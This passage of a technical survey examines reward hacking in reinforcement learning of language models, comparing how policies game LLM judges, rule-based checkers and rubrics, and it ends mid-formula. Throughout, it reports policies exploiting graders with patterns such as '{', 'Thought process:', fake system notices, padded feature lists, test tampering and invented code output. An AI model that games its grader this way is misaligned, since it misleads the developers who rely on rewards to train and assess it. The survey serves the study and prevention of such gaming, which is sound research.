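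Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried changing the rubric throughout training. They first confirmed that a model can game a rubric by training Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator. In medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

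Their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. A stock opening that satisfies a vague criterion such as "well-organized" then earns nothing extra when that criterion is dropped. In science, policies trained this way finished at about 53%, compared with 46% with the ordinary rubric. Their scores declined less, but still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks.

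## Which reward is gamed most when the task is held fixed?

On maths problems with known answers, policies game LLM judges more than they game programs that compare answers. But programs can be gamed too. In a study of written explanations, policies gamed two programs that didn't account for irrelevant content, while using an LLM judge for a narrow task did no measurable harm.

### A rule and a judge on the same maths problems

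The most direct comparison comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read the problem, the true answer and the policy's response, then scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Either way, correctness was worth up to 2 points, and the policy earned the same extra points for following a format. The researchers also varied the regularization, an extra term that restrains training. These are the accuracies on test problems:

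| Regularization | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy nearly doubled its accuracy when trained with the rule and lost almost all of it when trained with the judge. A KL penalty narrowed the accuracy gap between the two rewards from 71 percentage points to 17, and gradient regularization narrowed it to 8. Training with the judge produced the worse policy in every pairing, even though the judge was given the right answer.

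When trained without regularization, the smaller policy gamed the judge by filling its responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags. The researchers measured accuracy with a rule, which may favour policies trained on a rule. The rule may also have failed to parse some correct answers from the judge-trained policy because of the extra symbols.

The figures for the smaller policy are averages over three runs, and the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. Each figure for the larger policy comes from one run, so the size of the collapse to 1.9% is less certain. The judge was also weak, with no more parameters than the larger policy. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs on identical prompts suggest that a stronger judge would have been harder to game, though their strong grader cost substantially more to run.

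The rule-based reward also had a weakness, because a wrong answer in perfect format could earn 3 of the 5 available points under the values that Ackermann and colleagues list. The smaller policy focused too much on format when trained without regularization. Gradient regularization made it follow the format slightly less well but solve more problems.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH with a rule-based reward and no regularization. In the categories where accuracy started below 20%, it rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, accuracy was slightly higher at the end than at step 250. The researchers describe this as hacking the rule by focusing on easy questions. This is a loose use of "hacking", because the policy still had to answer those questions correctly to earn the reward.

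### How gradient regularization works

Gradient regularization discourages a policy from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward a lot. The objective is

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where the gradient describes how steeply the average reward changes as the weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method assumes that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. For example, if x is the distance from the top of a peak, an exploit might earn 1 − 100x² and an honest solution 0.95 − x². Training relies on random samples, so the policy never sits exactly at the top. At a distance of 0.02, the exploit earns 0.960 and the honest solution 0.950, so ordinary training favours the exploit. But the slope there is 4 for the exploit and only 0.04 for the honest solution. The penalty is γ times the squared slope. With γ at 0.001, the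 value used in the maths experiments, it lowers the exploit to 0.944 and leaves the honest solution at 0.950.

Calculating how the gradient's length changes would normally require second derivatives, which take a lot of compute for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues instead estimate the change by computing the gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it, computing the gradient again and comparing the two. In their MATH experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

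Their theoretical argument links narrow peaks to grading errors. Suppose that two responses are so alike that their true rewards can differ by at most a, but the grader's scores for them differ by more than K, where K is larger than a. The grader must then be overstating the difference. If the policy writes such a pair with probability p, the grader's average loss on preference comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

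2 × (σ(K) − σ(a))² × p

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. With K = 2, a = 0.5 and p = 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.013. A policy that avoids steep peaks produces fewer of these pairs, so the grader stays more accurate on what the policy writes.

The experiments partly support this. When the unregularized policy began to game the maths judge, the gradient grew. In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries, the gradient and the reward model's errors shrank together. But the argument depends on similar responses having similar true rewards, and in maths, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The method could also fail against a broad exploit. If a judge accepted almost anything with headings and bullet points, small changes to a response wouldn't affect its score, so the penalty would do little.

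Some of gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty may also come from the settings. Gradient regularization ran with a higher learning rate, and the researchers didn't tune the strength of either method for the maths tasks.

### Strict rules and more flexible models

Rules that compare answers are hard to game partly because they are strict, and strictness has a cost. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured it using precision and recall:

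precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

Recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Precision also depends on how many answers are correct, so it is not simply 1 minus the false-positive rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker with a recall of 78% accepts 468 of them and 5 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%. If a weaker policy gets only 100 of the 1,000 right, the same error rates give 78 correct acceptances and about 11 wrong ones, and precision falls to 88%.

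Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Every checker had a precision of about 99% or higher on every dataset. But on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset for the checkers, recall was only 78% to 88%. One checker rejected "45°" because the answer key had π/4. On questions from a wider range of subjects, such as physics and finance, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

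Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, because only those models could solve the problems whose answers were hard to match. A rule that works well early in training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

Language models can recognize more of these equivalent answers. General-Verifier is one of the trained checkers that Zhao and colleagues tested with empty answers. On Skywork-OR1, it had a recall of 95.8%, compared with 87.7% for the best rule-based checker, and its precision was slightly lower, at 98.0% compared with 98.8%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no training as a checker recognized only 72.1% of the correct answers, perhaps because it overthought simple cases.

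To compare the checkers in training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One reward used only rules. The others added a language model that re-examined only the answers the rules had rejected. The added model could accept correct answers the rules had wrongly rejected, or accept wrong ones, but it couldn't reject anything the rules had accepted.

The maths columns in this table are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the science test:

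| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR (maths) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (maths) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (mixed subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an untrained reasoning model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the researchers' fine-tuned checker | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

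Policies gamed only the fine-tuned checker. On DeepScaleR, the checker's reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. The table gives the best checkpoint from each run, so the 55.6 was measured before the collapse.

The rules were never gamed in these runs, but they didn't produce the best policies. Because the rules rejected some correct answers, policies trained on them alone scored about 2 to 4 points lower than policies trained with General-Verifier added. Adding the fine-tuned checker instead led to a larger loss on two of the three datasets, and on the mixed subjects it left the policy slightly worse than before training. Choosing between rules and a model therefore means weighing a modest, steady loss from the rules against the risk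 of a larger loss from the model.

Policies gamed the checker that was more accurate on fixed answers, so that accuracy didn't predict which checker was risky. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this checker from the untrained reasoning model in the table. Fine-tuning raised average recall from 49% to 62% and average precision from 68% to 73% across the DeepScaleR answers and the other sets, counting only answers that the rules had failed to accept.

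Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for rules alone and 20.4% with the untrained reasoning model. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to exploit. Omitting it can't be enough to prevent gaming, because policies still gamed the judges in Wang's GSM8K experiments, which gave one-word verdicts. Unlike xVerify, those judges had no reference answer and no special training.

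### Two programs that policies gamed more than a judge

In the maths experiments, the program checked nearly everything the researchers cared about. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that checked only part of what they cared about. The policy saw an AI agent's request to use a tool, a security system's rules, and the system's decision to allow or block the request. It then wrote two to four sentences naming the features of the request that had led to the decision.

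Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program could therefore test them all and find every minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. For example, if a rule blocks interns from sending credentials to public websites, the role, the credentials and the destination might form such a set.

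The true reward compared the features named in the explanation with these sets. Precision is the share of named features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

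The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against this exact reward and against several flawed versions of it, while the exact reward scored every response in the background. The main flawed versions were:

- a sufficiency check, which measured how far the named features guaranteed the decision
- a recall-only check, which ignored precision
- an outcome-only check, which looked only for the right decision word
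- an LLM judge, Claude Haiku, which listed the features that the explanation named so that a program could score them
- random errors, which changed whether each feature counted as named

The sufficiency check gave a score of 1.0 to one response that named eight features when only three mattered, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The response's true score was 0.55, with a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1.

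### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality, including accurate ones, partial ones and ones padded with every feature. Before training, they used these to measure each reward's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. A perfect ranking gives 0, and a reward that gives every explanation the same score gives 0.5.

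For a grader that only passes or fails responses, comparing a random good response with a random bad one gives

selection error = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2

where J is Gupta and Joshi's measure of the remaining learning signal. Selection error extends the same idea to graders that give partial credit.

The researchers also measured whether each reward scored the test explanations too high on average, which they call optimistic, or too low, which they call pessimistic. The size of this average error need not matter in training. If a grader takes 0.2 off every score, the group mean also falls by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same.

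These results are for requests governed by rules the policy hadn't trained on, with two values where there were two runs. The true score before training was 0.731.

| Training reward | Selection error | Average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random errors, 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
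| Random errors, 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall-only check | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only check | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency and recall-only checks are the clear cases of gaming. In the first sufficiency run, the check's score was 0.940 at the end, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The number of features named per response rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The responses also got shorter, so monitoring for longer answers would not have revealed the padding.

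The outcome-only check failed in another way, without being exploited. Almost every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses in a group usually earned the same reward and every advantage was zero. As a result, the policy received no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

The random errors slowed or reversed learning but didn't give the policy a consistent way to game the reward. With a 15% error rate on each of ten features, about 80% of responses had at least one error.

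### Why the judge did no harm

The run with the judge ended at 0.865, about the same as the exact reward's average of 0.871. This judge had a much narrower task than the judges that policies gamed in earlier experiments. It only identified which features an explanation mentioned, and didn't decide whether the explanation was good. An empty opening such as "Thought process:" mentions no features, so it would earn nothing. If a policy padded its answer with irrelevant features, an accurate list would include them and the formula would lower the score.

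A policy might still find wording that makes the judge leave irrelevant features off the list, and one run can't rule that out. It is also unclear whether the judge should be classified as pessimistic. It scored the prepared explanations too low on average, but at the start of training it gave the policy's responses 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Selection error seems the better guide because the advantage depends on how responses compare within a group.

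This result is consistent with the one on GSM8K, where the rule checked the answer the researchers wanted and the judge assessed correctness more loosely. In the explanation task, the sufficiency and recall-only programs ignored padding, while the judge's output went into a formula that penalized padding.

### Can selection error predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the 13 runs with flawed rewards:

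loss of true score ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The loss is relative to training on the exact reward. In the formula, b was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic reward caused about 2.3 times as much loss for the same selection error and learning signal. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had a signal. The formula gives a loss of 0.207 for that run, and the measured loss was 0.204. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so the close match isn't a successful prediction.

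Training against the sufficiency check also reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, which used different software, a second model and other settings. In seven of them, the loss was more than twice its standard error. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the original average of 0.218. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the difference. Optimistic rewards still did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the ratio between the two could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5. Selection error can therefore help a developer spot a risky reward, but not predict how much training on it will lower performance.

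True performance can also fall because training is unstable, even without gaming. In an earlier version of the experiment that didn't limit the size of updates, one policy trained on the true reward fell to 0.401. Only a control run with the true reward can distinguish the effects of a bad grader from those of unstable training.

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer pessimistic rewards when they have to choose. This makes sense when a policy can easily produce whatever the grader overrates. The evidence is mixed for random errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage than false positives, but in the comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, results were slightly better with false negatives. Results from Huang and colleagues also show that a very strict grader has drawbacks even when nobody games it.

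An F1 score alone can hide gaming, even when it is measured exactly. The researchers tested the trained models on five real access policies that none had seen before. The model trained on the sufficiency check still named nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It had the highest F1 score, 0.779, because its very high recall made up for the extra features it named, though the differences in F1 between the models were within the margin of error.

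### The missing comparison with learned reward models

None of the three studies compares a programmatic check, a judge and a reward model trained on preferences on one task:

| Study | What it holds fixed | What it finds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Maths problems, starting model and format points | Policies trained with the judge were less accurate under every form of regularization | Large policies, frontier judges and repeat runs with the 1.5B policy |
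| Huang and colleagues | Training problems within each comparison and the starting model | Policies gamed one added model but not the rules, which rejected many correct answers | Training with a model-based checker alone |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Explanation task, starting model and an exact background score | Policies gamed two incomplete programs, while the judge did no measurable harm | Judges of overall quality, policies above 4 billion parameters and repeat runs with the judge |

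A brief literature search found no study that compares all three rewards on the same task. The closest is Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison of a learned reward model with rubrics, in which neither was consistently ahead. The study had no programmatic check because its task, open-ended medical advice, has no single answer to match.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models against learned reward models, but on general instructions instead of maths. GPT-4.1-nano compared each policy's responses with reference responses. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose only from 20.6% to 21.7%. It reached 27.6% with a KL penalty and 29.2% with gradient regularization. Regularization made a large difference, as it did with the maths judge. But comparing these win rates with the GSM8K accuracies can't show which grader is easier to game, because the task and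 the measure of success both changed.

Researchers could test this directly on maths problems. They could train a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting policy, then train separate copies of that policy against the reward model, an LLM judge and a rule-based grader. A separate check of the answers could show when each reward stopped tracking accuracy. The result would depend on the quality of each grader, so the experiment would need weak and strong versions of all three.

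## Why does training find some loopholes and miss others?

A policy is most likely to exploit a flaw in its grader if its responses already contain the triggering pattern fairly often and the grader usually accepts them. A grader's error rate alone is a poor predictor of exploitation, because the policy may almost never write the responses that the grader wrongly accepts. The damage also depends on the kind of error. Training can still work when the grader makes many random mistakes, but a single error that the policy can trigger reliably may ruin the policy's performance.

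### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* calculates a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards per training step that the starting policy would earn with it:

exposure = responses per step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per training step. If 4% of them use a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the judge rewards an average of about 6.1 such responses per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.6). If only 0.3% use another pattern, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, the average is about 0.7. Training therefore rewards the common pattern nearly nine times as often, even though the judge is more likely to accept the rare one.

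In the paper's experiments, exploitation began after a pattern had earned a few hundred rewards. The researchers fitted a formula to the timing:

step at which exploitation begins ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For the common pattern in the example, this gives step 43. For the rare one, it gives about step 412, and by then the common one would probably have taken over.

### Predicting the first exploit

The researchers tested seven judges on 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges, including "{", "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Each judge compared responses with the correct answer to a maths problem. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% but almost never accepted the other patterns.

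The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so their exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. The judges' weaknesses stayed the same across versions while the policy's tendency to write each pattern changed, so any difference in what training exploited had to come from that tendency or from chance.

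They then did 36 main GRPO runs of 300 steps, including three with an unseeded policy. A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs, none of them unseeded. They also recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Six used policies seeded with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern.

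| Prediction of the first exploited pattern | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the 6 two-pattern runs | Correct in the 4 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Highest false-positive rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Most common in the policy's responses | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the most common nor the one that the judge accepted most often. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. The researchers chose the ten further runs so that the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions, which makes the simpler predictions look worse in those runs than they would in general.

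The results help explain why policies in Huang and colleagues' experiments gamed a fine-tuned checker but not the less accurate model it came from. The fine-tuned checker accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard problems, they exploited the fine-tuned checker in every run and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original's highest exposure passed 1.92, the lowest value that led to exploitation in any main run.

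All this evidence comes from one small policy, short runs and maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain. An audit can measure exposure only for patterns someone thought to test, and a larger policy may find others.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred only in the run on hard problems. There were no pairs in which it occurred only in the run on easy problems.

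The main reason is that GRPO gives a larger advantage to a reward that few other responses earn. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

These values are slightly lower than in the earlier GRPO examples because the standard deviation here divides by 7 instead of 8. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of about 1.81 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

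The judge also rejects some attempts at an exploit, and those get a negative advantage. Counting both outcomes, the average advantage of a pattern that the judge accepts with probability a is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern accepted 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.96 when q is 21% and −0.08 when q is 64%. On easy problems, honest attempts pass more often than the exploit does, so training slightly discourages the exploit. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models returned to tampering with tests when honest solutions earned little reward. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, but the gap in advantage remained among problems from a single source.

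### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because training then changes how often the policy writes each pattern and the rewards each response is compared with in its group. If the policy now writes "{" almost every time and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, q is close to 69%. A pattern accepted 86% of the time then has a positive average advantage, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. In both runs where the researchers seeded "{" and "Thought process:" with these acceptance rates, "{" spread first and "Thought process:" later replaced it.

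In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had originally used to exploit the judge. The policy found another pattern both times, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

### Does exposure explain gaming of tests and reward models?

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested only judges, so applying its account to other graders is an inference. The nearest evidence for unit tests is Zhang's audit of MBPP, which came close to measuring exposure for each exercise. The audit predicted well where wrong programs would earn rewards, but those programs didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang doubled its length. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the wrong programs' share of the rewards stayed flat in one and fell in the other.

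The difference may be that "{" can earn rewards on any problem, while a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one exercise, so rewarding it teaches the policy little about passing other tests. Zhang therefore treats the audit as a measure of exposure to loopholes, not of the damage they eventually cause.

Test tampering is more like "{" because it works on every task, so its exposure depends mostly on how often the policy tries it. That could explain why EleutherAI's models were slow to learn exploits until the prompt suggested looking for them. It also fits most of Khalifa and colleagues' results, although Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. If a policy copied the 1.2% rate of cheating in their fine-tuning examples and every cheat passed, 256 responses would contain about three rewarded cheats. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also cites CATCH, a coding testbed where the onset of cheating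 depended on both the model's initial tendency to cheat and how hard it was to earn rewards.

Learned reward models have no acceptance rate, but the average advantage of responses with a particular feature could be used instead. How often a feature appears at the start of training may matter less for one such as length, because a policy can make its answers slightly longer and get slightly more reward each time, without having to find a complete exploit by chance.

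### Can training tolerate an imperfect grader?

Two papers argue that training can succeed despite a grader's mistakes. One of them, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with deliberately corrupted test results. Most runs made a new random draw each time a prompt came up and, with a fixed probability, inverted every result for all its responses. When that probability was 20% or less, the average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these gaps, and the loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

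Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. At 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal on average. Corrupting responses one at a time does more harm because it changes their ranking within the group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean rewards. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

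*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used real judges instead of artificial errors. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, and three frontier models scored the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, scored on average 1 percentage point lower than those trained with the best judge tested. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and the frontier models may miss some of the same flaws as the cheaper judges.

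The same experiments also show that judges with similar average error rates can produce very different training results. On hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, with an F1 of about 0.76. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best. When Qwen3 8B judged a policy that started as a copy of the same model, the policy ended up worse than before training. The paper doesn't establish why.

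Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors more directly by adding them to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or response. These were the typical results:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
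|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

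Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With "Certainly", the policy added the word and otherwise reasoned much as before. With "python", it wrote code and invented the output because it could not run the code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get under an exact checker. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. Under an exact checker, each correct response would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in one correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

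Common triggers tended to cause collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to stop improvement early when it was positive. Rare triggers usually faded away when their conditional advantage was negative, but could spread along with correct answers when it was positive. How often a trigger appears therefore affects whether the policy finds it, and the behaviour that comes with it affects how much harm it does.

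Reducing the number of errors doesn't always help. A checker that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value did worse than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that its errors trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic rejections were much less harmful in these experiments. When the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both could then improve at arithmetic. But a policy can't recover this way if the checker rejects every possible answer to a type of question.

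The two sides of the dispute therefore mostly studied different kinds of error. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, but not a random one, which may never reward the same response again. The faulty MBPP tests fall between these cases because each test repeats its mistake, but usually on only one exercise. "Good enough" is a reasonable conclusion for random errors and for some real judges, but not for a grader with a flaw that the policy can easily trigger.

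### When accepted errors multiply

Neither exposure nor conditional advantage says exactly when wrong answers will start to crowd out correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this, using an idealised form of training with very small steps and no sampling noise. Their grader gives a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts every correct response, along with some wrong ones. The wrong share of accepted responses, q, grows when

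(w − c) · (c − r) + q × |w − c|² > 0

Here w, c and r are the directions in which changing the policy's weights most increases the log-probability of accepted wrong responses, correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The dot product of two directions is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

The first term, which the paper calls leakage, measures whether moving the policy from rejected responses towards correct ones also moves it from correct ones towards accepted errors. Leakage can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because errors that already earn rewards influence the next update. If leakage is −0.2 and |w − c|² is 1, training moves the policy from correct responses towards accepted errors once those errors make up more than 20% of accepted responses. Both values change during training, so the threshold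 does too.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses between a correct answer, an incorrect answer that the grader accepts and an answer that it rejects, with a separate adjustable weight for each. The condition is then that the accepted incorrect answer is already more likely than the correct one. This resembles the result for exposure, because the behaviour that earns more of the rewards at the start increases its lead.

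Correct answers can increase even as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 30%, correct answers increase from 40% to 42% of all responses. If the wrong share rises to 40% instead, correct answers fall to 36%, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

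Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably detect these errors from the training record alone, even a record that includes every prompt, response, reward and change to the policy's weights. Two otherwise identical runs can get the same verdicts from the same grader even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Their records are then identical, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. A detector that raises an alarm in the second run must therefore also raise a false alarm in the first.

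By the same argument, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Moving the policy away from an accepted response helps if the response is wrong and hurts if it is right. A KL penalty can't guarantee this either, because it contains no information about which accepted responses are correct.

These limits apply to what can be guaranteed, and a monitor can still work in practice. Anyone who knows that "{" can't be the answer to a maths problem has information the reward doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap worked well in their rubric experiments, but this proof implies its success depends on features of those tasks.

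Assuming that the grader accepts every correct response simplifies the analysis, because any fall in correct answers must then come from the policy shifting towards accepted errors. If the acceptance rate stays the same, reducing those errors must increase correct answers by the same amount. Real graders often reject some correct responses, as the rule-based maths checkers that Huang and colleagues tested did. With such a grader, training could reduce accepted errors and still lower total accuracy, if rejected correct answers disappear faster than accepted correct answers increase. The limits on detection still hold, and the growth condition still applies among accepted responses.

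### Correcting training with audits

Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for some training steps. Using it every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Moya and colleagues instead audit some accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. They then adjust each update to make the audited errors less likely:

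update = g − λ × (e with its component along g removed)

where g is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, e is the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing the component along g means that the correction doesn't slow the rise in acceptance.

For example, suppose that g = (1, 0), e = (0.6, 0.8) and the audits cover all the errors. Without a correction, each extra point of acceptance consists of 0.6 points of errors and 0.4 points of correct answers. With λ = 1, the update becomes (1, −0.8), and acceptance still rises by 1 point, but errors fall by 0.04 and correct answers rise by 1.04. With λ = 0.5, errors still rise by 0.28, so a weak correction only slows the increase in errors.

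The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited about a quarter.

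This test favoured the method because the researchers had first trained the model on plenty of correct answers, the exploit was simple, and the audits were always right. A large run would also need many audits. If half of the roughly 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had been accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would have meant more than 600,000 audits. A stronger automatic grader would probably have to do most of them, and its mistakes would affect the correction.

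### Testing whether format explains the score

The Evaluator Stress Test needs fewer correctness labels because it builds in an assumption about what should matter. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two kinds of changes to a response and have the judge score it again. One changes the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, while keeping the meaning. The other paraphrases the content or extracts its key information while keeping the format. The test then calculates

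G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

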